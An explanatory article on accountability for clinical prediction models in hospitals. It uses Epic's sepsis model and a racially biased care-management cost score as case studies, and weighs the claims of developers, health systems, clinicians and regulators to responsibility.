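# Who is responsible for a clinical AI model after a hospital switches it on

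## How a prediction model reaches the bedside, and what owning it can mean

A clinical prediction model is software that uses a patient's record to score the risk of some event, such as sepsis, a sudden deterioration or a year of heavy medical need. It runs in the background, reading diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs as hospital staff enter them. It recalculates the score every few minutes or every hour and notifies a clinician when the score passes a set level. A model can distinguish sick patients from well ones less accurately in one hospital than in another, and its accuracy can change over the years even if nobody changes the code. Someone ought to be responsible for how a model performs, but clinicians, hospitals, software companies and lawyers have not settled who.

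Sepsis, organ failure caused by the body's own response to an infection, is a good example of the problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) puts sepsis hospitalisations among US adults at 1.7 million a year. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so a program that spots sepsis an hour or two sooner is valuable, and many hospitals run one. Probably the most widespread comes from Epic Systems, which also makes the record software those hospitals use. By August 2025 the second version of its sepsis model was live in 731 US hospitals, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

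### From training data to the nurse's screen

Epic, the developer, made the early choices. It chose an ensemble of many small decision trees whose outputs add up to one score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic started with some 900 candidate variables and ended with 66 inputs. Epic trained the model on records from three health systems and decided what the model should count as sepsis.

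That decision matters because medicine has several working definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues looked at 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts. They counted 5,832 cases of sepsis by the definition Epic had trained on (Sepsis-3, which researchers tend to use) and 2,366 by a version of the definition American hospitals use to report their quality of care.

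The health system then has to connect the model to its own records. Each input, such as a blood test, needs a pointer to the field where the hospital files it. At Mass General Brigham, the health system's own staff did this mapping, then retrained Epic's design on about 250,000 local visits. At Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the model without any local training. The two health systems therefore had models with the same name but trained on different data, and it is fair to ask who made the one at Mass General Brigham.

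A careful health system next runs the model in silent mode, using live patient data but hiding the output from clinicians. Epic gives each customer a tool to check the sepsis model against its own patient population, according to the company's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021). Duke University Hospital built its own model, Sepsis Watch, and ran it silently for three months. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) that clinical leaders there reviewed 50 high-risk cases to test the alert level.

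Somebody also has to set the alert threshold. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages; at Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the second version, and it leaves the final number to each health system. The company took the same position in 2021. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quoted its view that every health system must balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user.

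Hospitals have no agreed way to choose the alert threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that it should be chosen for medical reasons. They explain that acting on every patient whose risk is 10% or more means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case, which makes sense only if catching a case does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm. This reasoning works only if the score is a real probability, and Epic's is not. Duke's team paid close attention to staffing. One nurse would watch the screen, and everyone agreed that the nurse should get at most four high-risk alerts an hour. The team looked for a threshold that kept the number of alerts down and the share of true alerts up. UC San Diego, which also built its own model, set the threshold at the score that caught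 80% of septic patients, according to Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.

The health system also decides who gets the alert. San Diego chose emergency nurses because they open patients' charts all the time, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 or 20 patients and never see the message. The nurse picks a response from a short menu: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. The software then holds back further alerts on that patient for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the answer. Nurses chose to notify the doctor more than half the time. At Duke, the alert went to a rapid response nurse, who phoned the emergency physician about every high-risk patient. The attending physician had to independently confirm the need for treatment before a patient went onto the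 treatment list.

Wording and default settings also affect the last step. HIMSS's *sepsis case study* (2024) describes a health system in Arkansas that shows clinicians the line "Per system protocol, lactate is required to be ordered" (lactate is a blood test used in working up sepsis). The order is already selected, so a single click accepts it. The clinician who clicks has acted, but with much less involvement than the Duke physician who took a phone call and went to look at the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies deal inconsistently with who receives the alert, what threshold prompts escalation and whether staff can manage the number of alerts.

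### What the accuracy figures measure

Arguments about how a model behaves usually turn on a handful of measures, and an invented hospital makes them easier to tell apart.

If 50 of 1,000 admitted patients have sepsis, the model flags 30 and misses 20, because its sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flags, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it leaves unflagged, is 90%, so it wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Staff therefore get 125 alerts, 30 of them true. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 30 divided by 125, or 24%.

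Now suppose the mix of patients changes so that only 25 in 1,000 have sepsis, but the software, threshold, sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Per 1,000 admissions | 50 with sepsis | 25 with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 30 | 15 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 95 | about 98 |
| PPV | 24% | 13% |

The general rule, which Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, set out, is

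PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. When a condition is rare, the healthy majority supplies most of the alarms even if the model is wrong about only a small fraction of them. A PPV of 24% is less dreadful than it looks, all the same. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that an early warning score can be useful well below 50%, since a false alarm may cost only a brief assessment and a missed case may cost a life. At 24% staff check about four patients for each real case. At 13% they check seven or eight, and somewhere along that road they stop paying attention.

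The AUROC would not reflect this change. It is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on how many patients have sepsis. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every predicted risk by 100, which leaves the AUROC the same even though a patient in grave danger now appears safe. Checking calibration, the match between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur, would reveal the problem. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to have sepsis. In the invented hospital, a model that was well calibrated at 50 cases would overstate the risk at 25.

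Wong and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on local patients, and compared them at the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, but not in the order that the arithmetic above would predict. Sepsis was more common at the University of Michigan (5.9% of visits) than at MetroHealth in Cleveland (2.2%), yet Michigan had the lower PPV (13% against 20%) because its specificity was 83%, compared with 96% at MetroHealth. Introductory accounts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test and mention in passing that the population can shift them. Between these two hospitals, the difference in specificity affected PPV more than the difference in prevalence did. The score that gave 60% sensitivity also varied,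 from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could end up with an alarm that performs quite differently.

A model's measured performance also depends on whether its predictions are assessed per hospital stay or per hour. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions hourly, which is closer to what a clinician on shift experiences, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the ratio rose to about 24 to one. They then simulated muting, which blocks further alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They explain that early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis block the alerts that would have been correct. Hospitals choose whether to mute alerts, so a developer could supply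 a sound model and a hospital could undo much of its performance by trying to spare nurses from repeated alerts.

### Four things people call ownership

Clinicians find it hard to say who owns a model that so many people have worked on. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), an interview study, participants were unsure who would answer for an AI-influenced decision that harmed a patient. The possibilities they named were the clinician who accepted the recommendation, the hospital that approved the tool, the developer, the regulator and the wider system. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" and "owner" each have several meanings.

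Legal liability is the obligation to compensate once a court or a settlement has assigned fault. Professional accountability is the competence, checking and honest documentation that a clinician owes to patients, colleagues and a licensing body. Operational authority is the power to change the threshold, restrict the model to certain wards or switch it off. Regulatory duty is what a statute or an agency requires of a party whether or not anyone is harmed. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how several agencies share regulation in the United States. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they reach the market, and the federal office for health information technology requires disclosures about predictive tools. Much depends on how a tool is classified,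 and Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses "institutional governance" where this list has operational authority, and *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) adds an ethical duty to be open with patients about the use of AI. Operational authority is narrower than institutional governance and more useful for a live risk score, because a hospital can have a stewardship committee, a standing body that approves and tracks its models, and still have nobody on duty overnight who is allowed to turn one off.

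An invented case shows how widely the four can be separated. A small-town hospital rents its record system, which includes a sepsis model, from a large health system. The hospital's laboratory then changes the code under which it files a blood test. The model stops receiving the result, but it accepts missing values, so it keeps producing scores, which are now too low. A feverish, confused man of 70 comes in. His score peaks at 19, below the alert threshold of 25, so no alert fires. The emergency physician attributes his confusion to age and sends him to a ward, where he dies of sepsis.

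The family sues and the hospital settles, which is a matter of legal liability. The state medical board looks into the physician's judgement, which is a matter of professional accountability. Only the analytics director at the large health system can repair the mapping or switch the model off, but she pays none of the settlement and nobody calls her about the fault until June. The developer owes a regulator documentation about the model's design and testing. It filed that documentation correctly, but the documentation does not cover one laboratory's change to one code.

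Agyei calls this sort of gap an "accountability vacuum", but adds that this does not mean the law is absent. Ngwu (2026), writing about heart tests in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, says governance works only when someone has "both the information and authority to act". An operational owner is a named person or unit with the authority and the duty to change, restrict or switch off a live model. Having such an owner would provide the authority, but the information has to come from somewhere else.

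Some say the clinician should answer for the model, because the clinician sees the patient and can disregard the score. Duke told its clinicians to weigh the output against everything else they knew and to confirm or dismiss the diagnosis themselves. This argument is weakest when the model fails to send an alert. Others say the health system is responsible, because it maps the data, sets the threshold, chooses who receives the output and can turn the model off. The case for the developer is that it chose the inputs and the training target, knows the design best, and is the only party with customers at hundreds of hospitals, where a fault might show up as a pattern.

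The remaining answer is to divide the work in writing before the model goes live. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) proposes making such a document a condition of deployment. It would state who is responsible for development, integration, local validation, routine monitoring, incident review, user training and the authority to suspend use, and when one party hands over to another. The small-town hospital needed an entry naming the person the laboratory must tell before changing a code.

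## Two documented failures: a sepsis alert and a care-management score

The small-town hospital is hypothetical, but researchers have studied two real models in enough detail to ask who could have caught the fault in each. One is the original version of Epic's sepsis model, and the other is a score that health systems used to pick chronically ill patients for extra help.

### An alert that hundreds of hospitals switched on

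According to Jercich, Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 after developing and checking it on 405,000 patient encounters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the records came from three anonymous health care organisations. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each input, such as a laboratory result or a medication order, a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a score, here from 0 to 100. Dutta and colleagues describe the weights as static, so hospitals could change the alert threshold but all used the same formula. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

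Early signs were decent. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), Bennett, Russell and colleagues tested the model in a five-hospital system and concluded that it predicted sepsis "moderately accurately", and better than the early warning score already in use there. Epic's own documents put the AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. By 2021 the company counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

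Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then published what they described as the first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They retrospectively analysed 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much closer to chance (0.5) than Epic's figures were. At an alert threshold of 6, the sensitivity was 33%, the specificity 83% and the PPV 12%.

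The model raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations, nearly one in five. About 840 of those patients had sepsis. The model raised no alert for another 1,709 patients who had sepsis.

Even the figure of 840 overstates the benefit, because an alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics gives the doctor little new information. The Michigan researchers therefore counted the flagged septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, and found 183. The model flagged 38 hospitalisations for each of these patients, whom clinicians had apparently missed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* gives the result as 7% of the septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, which makes the model look worse than it was. The 183 are 7% of all 2,552 septic patients, including those whom clinicians treated promptly.

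### Why Michigan and Epic got different numbers

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis, as Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and timed the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may also never be billed for it, so the model could miss that patient without lowering its measured accuracy. The Michigan team looked for clinical evidence in the record. They counted patients who met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or who had a sepsis diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and a failing organ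 within six hours of each other.

Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, which caused a subtler problem. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotic order raises the score, which crosses the alert threshold at 2:20. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5:00. An evaluator who compares the alert with the criteria will credit the model with more than two and a half hours of warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

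To measure how much this matters, Kamran and colleagues evaluated the same model over shorter and shorter stretches of each stay, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic patients, at least one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

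| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When its predictions are scored over the whole hospital stay, the model appears to perform better than it did in Epic's own documents. When only predictions made before treatment begins are counted, it does no better than chance and flags one septic patient in five. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

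The bottom row somewhat understates the model's performance, because hospitals know less about a patient early on. The typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when treatment began and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On that comparison, about three-fifths of Epic's drop would have occurred even in a model that didn't use orders. The rest plausibly comes from Epic's model picking up on what doctors already suspected.

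Results elsewhere varied widely. Tuttle and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from external validations of version 1. Wong and colleagues found 0.65 to 0.84 in their 2026 study of four health systems. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A large academic centre like Michigan's may have been an unfavourable place to test it.

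Harris Health, a county health system in Houston, did no better, though. It switched on version 1 in December 2022, about a year and a half after the Michigan study came out and only weeks after Epic had released version 2. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 emergency visits at Harris Health's two hospitals through 2023. Clinicians got an alert in 7,183 of them. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV 7.6%. Over the whole hospital encounter the figures rose to about 41% and 31%, but half of the alerts on septic patients arrived after the sepsis had started, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The software showed the alert only when somebody opened the patient's chart, so some of the delay may have come from the workflow rather than the formula.

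### Epic's reply, and what the authors conceded

Epic disputed the Michigan study as soon as it appeared. In a statement quoted by Jercich, the company called the study's set-up hypothetical and objected that the researchers had "picked a low threshold value" suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch more cases. It said attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, which produces fewer false alarms. Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs and that accuracy figures were on its customer website.

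The threshold argument is weaker than it sounds. Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital's operations committee chose a threshold of 6 for its alerts, which is within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could only have lowered the sensitivity, which was already just 33%. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

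Epic had a stronger argument about the 183 patients, a figure both sides used. It said that if the model had been running live, it would probably have alerted clinicians to these patients, whom they might otherwise have missed. Whether finding 183 such patients in under a year justifies alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations depends on how much work each check creates for the ward and how many of the 183 would have received treatment sooner. A study of past records cannot settle the second point.

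There is less evidence on outcomes, and it is mixed. Epic (2021) publicised an independent study in which its sepsis warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes, without an increase in harmful overtreatment. When Kamran's paper came out, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported benefits. Kamran and colleagues cite another group that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. These findings can all be true. An alert that fires just after the first blood culture has not detected anything new, but it may still speed up antibiotics if it reaches someone who can act on it. A hospital that bought the model to find patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis would benefit much less.

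Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. He still thought that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and had little clinical meaning for a health system or its patients. So Epic's figure could be correct under its own definition of sepsis, and a hospital that read "AUROC 0.83" on an information sheet could still get the wrong idea of what it was buying.

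### Who could have withdrawn version 1

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a replacement model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The changes closely matched the complaints. According to company documents that STAT obtained for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders.

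In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 of the model and 95 were using version 2, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues. Michigan Medicine, whose researchers had published the best-known critique of the model, was apparently still relying on version 1 more than three years after that critique. Wong and colleagues state that all four of their study sites, including Michigan, used version 1 for live alerts until they installed version 2, and Michigan's data on version 2 begin in November 2024.

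Epic could have stopped supporting version 1 and set a date for the change, and any health system could have turned off its own copy. But retiring an alert takes a decision, and a replacement that needs local training takes staff time, whereas leaving the old one on takes neither. A public agency would have struggled even to learn of the problem because, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, nobody has to report centrally when faulty AI deprives a patient of proper care.

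| | Could have found the fault | Had the data | Had the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Yes, by testing against clinical criteria and dropping predictions made after treatment began | The formula, the training records and results from partner health systems | Disputed: Epic left thresholds and tuning to each customer |
| Health systems | Yes, if they had analysts, as Michigan did | Scores, treatments and outcomes for their own patients | Experts urged them to validate locally, but as advice |
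| Clinicians | Hardly: a missed case produces no alert to complain about | Only the patients they saw | Care of the patient, with no task of measuring the model |
| Public agencies | Only if somebody told them | No central reports | No reporting rule to enforce |

In an editorial accompanying the Michigan study, a group from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to employ data scientists who could evaluate such models, Fierce Healthcare reports. But for more complex models, which a hospital might be unable to check by itself, the group expected the developer to publish the performance, variables and settings, or provide code and data on request.

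Casey Ross of STAT put more of the blame on the developer. In a passage quoted in the AI Incident Database, Ross wrote that Epic's business goals, including staying dominant in the market, were clashing with the need for independent review. Epic's replacement project is some evidence against that reading, though the hundred-odd organisations still using version 1 lend it some support.

### A score that predicted cost

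Many American health systems run care-management programmes for people with complex, long-lasting illnesses. Enrolled patients get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients by future need. The care-management score was one of a class of commercial tools that health systems and insurers applied to some 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

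Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the care-management score at a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. They could also see all of the score's inputs, its outputs and the target its developer had trained it to predict, which outsiders rarely can. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. The software referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

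Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not accurately measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes, poorer kidney function and more severe anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer way to select patients. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. In the simulation, Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

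The developer had excluded race from the inputs, but the fault lay in what the software predicted, which was each patient's medical spending in the following year. This target assumed that people who need more care cost more. That is broadly true, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are just as ill. Black patients in this study generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and long-standing distrust of medicine. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

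The score predicted spending accurately. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores they cost $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the model's calibration against cost would have passed it as fair to both groups. *Dissecting racial bias* does not treat the choice of cost as foolish. The programmes existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost.

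### Changing the target

To test whether the choice of target caused the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each model predicted. They used two-thirds of the data for training, and the results below come from the remaining third. Each row describes the patients whom that model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

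| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness directly nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It was somewhat less accurate on cost and more accurate on illness. A health system that cared mostly about spending might still prefer the top row, but it would know the tradeoff it was making.

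Doctors had a chance to correct the score, because they decided whether to enrol patients below the automatic cut-off, but they hardly did so. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling people at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed "a small part" of the bias, which may overstate the correction.

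The developer, which the article does not name, responded rather well once it learned of the problem. The researchers had no contact with it until they had finished their analysis. It then repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and also found that at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the developer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers continued to work with the company, unpaid, aiming to put a better target into a future release.

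*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. That is true of the original study, but the developer replicated the result on 3.7 million people, which makes it hard to dismiss as peculiar to that centre.

### Who could have seen the bias

The hospital could have found the bias in the care-management score. It held the scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and patients' self-reported race, and the researchers needed little else. The developer could have found it too, since it reproduced the finding from records it already had. Doctors saw one patient at a time and could not have known from a single low score that it reflected years of undertreatment.

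Detecting the problem depended more on asking the right question than on having more data. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured stand-in for use of care. Someone had to compare the score with illness, separately for Black and White patients. That comparison does not need a large sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), which presents a method for finding distorted training targets, studied this same problem with a balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A mid-sized health system has that many patients, but it would also need a measure of illness to compare with cost and a reason to suspect that cost might not track illness.

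It is harder to say whose duty it was to prevent the failure. *AI health literacy* attributes it to data scientists who may not have realized how unequal access to care would affect a score built to predict cost, compliance staff who may have lacked the training to audit for that effect, and clinicians who may not have known what a low score could hide. Any of them might have helped, but the list doesn't establish whose job it was. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the score's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. The developer chose cost as the measure of need, so it was responsible for that choice. The hospital then used the score to fill places in its programme, although it held diagnoses that could have been used to test whether cost was a good measure of need.

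## The view that the clinician is responsible

In both of these failures, clinicians could overrule the software. Doctors at Michigan could ignore a sepsis alert or treat a patient who had none, and primary care doctors could enrol people whom the care-management score had ranked too low. Many doctors, and the bodies that license them, think the clinician is responsible.

### The licence and the last decision

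In the United States, state medical boards license physicians and can discipline them. The boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, set out its position in April 2024 in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It holds that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. Physicians need a reason to follow an AI recommendation, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If they depart from the recommendation, they should write down why and be ready to defend the choice. The Federation treats "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI" as a breach of professional duty.

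Physicians keep this duty even when someone else chose the software. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reads the guidance as holding doctors responsible even if the hospital supplies the tool. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) likewise applies to the board's licensees "Regardless of who introduces AI into the practice".

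The first argument for this view is that the clinician can know things the model doesn't. A model works from the record, but a doctor at the bedside can learn from a daughter that her father is never normally confused, or realise that a high lactate followed a seizure. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". The AMA also wants AI to assist physicians and never to decide alone (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). It has a separate framework for dividing liability.

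Making one licensed physician answerable also protects patients. A licensing board can question a physician, order retraining or end a career, but it cannot do any of this to software. A doctor who expects to answer for a decision has a strong reason to check it, and a patient's family knows whom to ask. If responsibility is spread across a hospital, a software company and a regulator, each can blame the others. The health professionals interviewed in Jordan named five candidates for blame, and a grieving family could struggle to get an answer from so many.

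The boards were also likely to describe responsibility in terms of physicians because, as the Federation notes, they regulate only physicians. The Federation also says that hospitals that select AI tools should train their physicians, give them reports on each tool's performance and regularly review whether it works. It says that how far a board holds a physician to account should depend on the tool, with closer scrutiny for software that comes nearer to practising medicine.

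Two years later, the position on decision support had barely changed. Brad Sherman, a Federation lawyer giving his personal views, told regulators that with such tools a human stays in the loop "and on the hook". In *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), he suggests that boards consider requiring a "named human accountable for each output".

Holding the clinician accountable protects a patient only if the clinician sees the model's output, can judge whether it is right, has time to do so and is free to reject it.

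### A patient the model never mentions

Clinicians see only part of what an alerting model produces, because a score below the alert threshold usually sends no message.

Suppose the doctors at the invented hospital from the first section judge every alert correctly, dismissing all 95 false alarms and treating all 30 true cases. The model still misses 20 septic patients, so its sensitivity remains 60%.

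One of those 20 is a 58-year-old woman who had bowel surgery two days ago. She takes paracetamol every six hours, which keeps her temperature down, and her score never reaches the threshold. No message about her arrives, so her doctor has no output to accept, reject or write a rationale about.

Somebody may of course notice her anyway. If *s* is the model's sensitivity and *c* is the share of unflagged septic patients whom staff find unaided, then

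share of septic patients found = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

With *s* at 60% and *c* at 50%, the hospital finds 80% of its cases. The second term comes from ordinary nursing and medical care, and reviewing alerts adds nothing to it. It may shrink if staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance. With *c* at 25%, the hospital finds 70% of its cases. If the same staff found 70% before the hospital switched on the model, it finds no more than before, even though its doctors handled every alert perfectly.

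There is some evidence that a lack of alerts reassures clinicians. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied specialists reading breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the specialists were more likely to miss it than colleagues who read the same films without software. The technology is old and the task is different, so the size of the effect on a sepsis ward is unknown.

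### Whether clinicians catch a model's errors

When clinicians see a model's output, the boards expect them to judge it independently. Federal device law relies on a similar idea when it exempts some software whose reasoning clinicians can review. Researchers have tested clinicians' judgement by deliberately giving them bad advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), describes the best-known experiment. The researchers asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to read written cases of patients with sudden respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Some cases included predictions from a standard model, and others included predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated patients aged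 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. About half of the participants also saw explanations of the predictions, which were heat maps meant to show which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
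| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The harm from the bad model was much larger than the benefit from the good one. Explanations hardly helped, since the gap of about two points between the bottom rows was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased. These results raise a problem for the boards' guidance on "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex to follow. The Federation accepts that a physician may be unable to trace such a tool's steps but still expects "a reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output. A heat map supports that kind of interpretation, but it didn't protect patients in this experiment.

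Training clinicians to evaluate AI output may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

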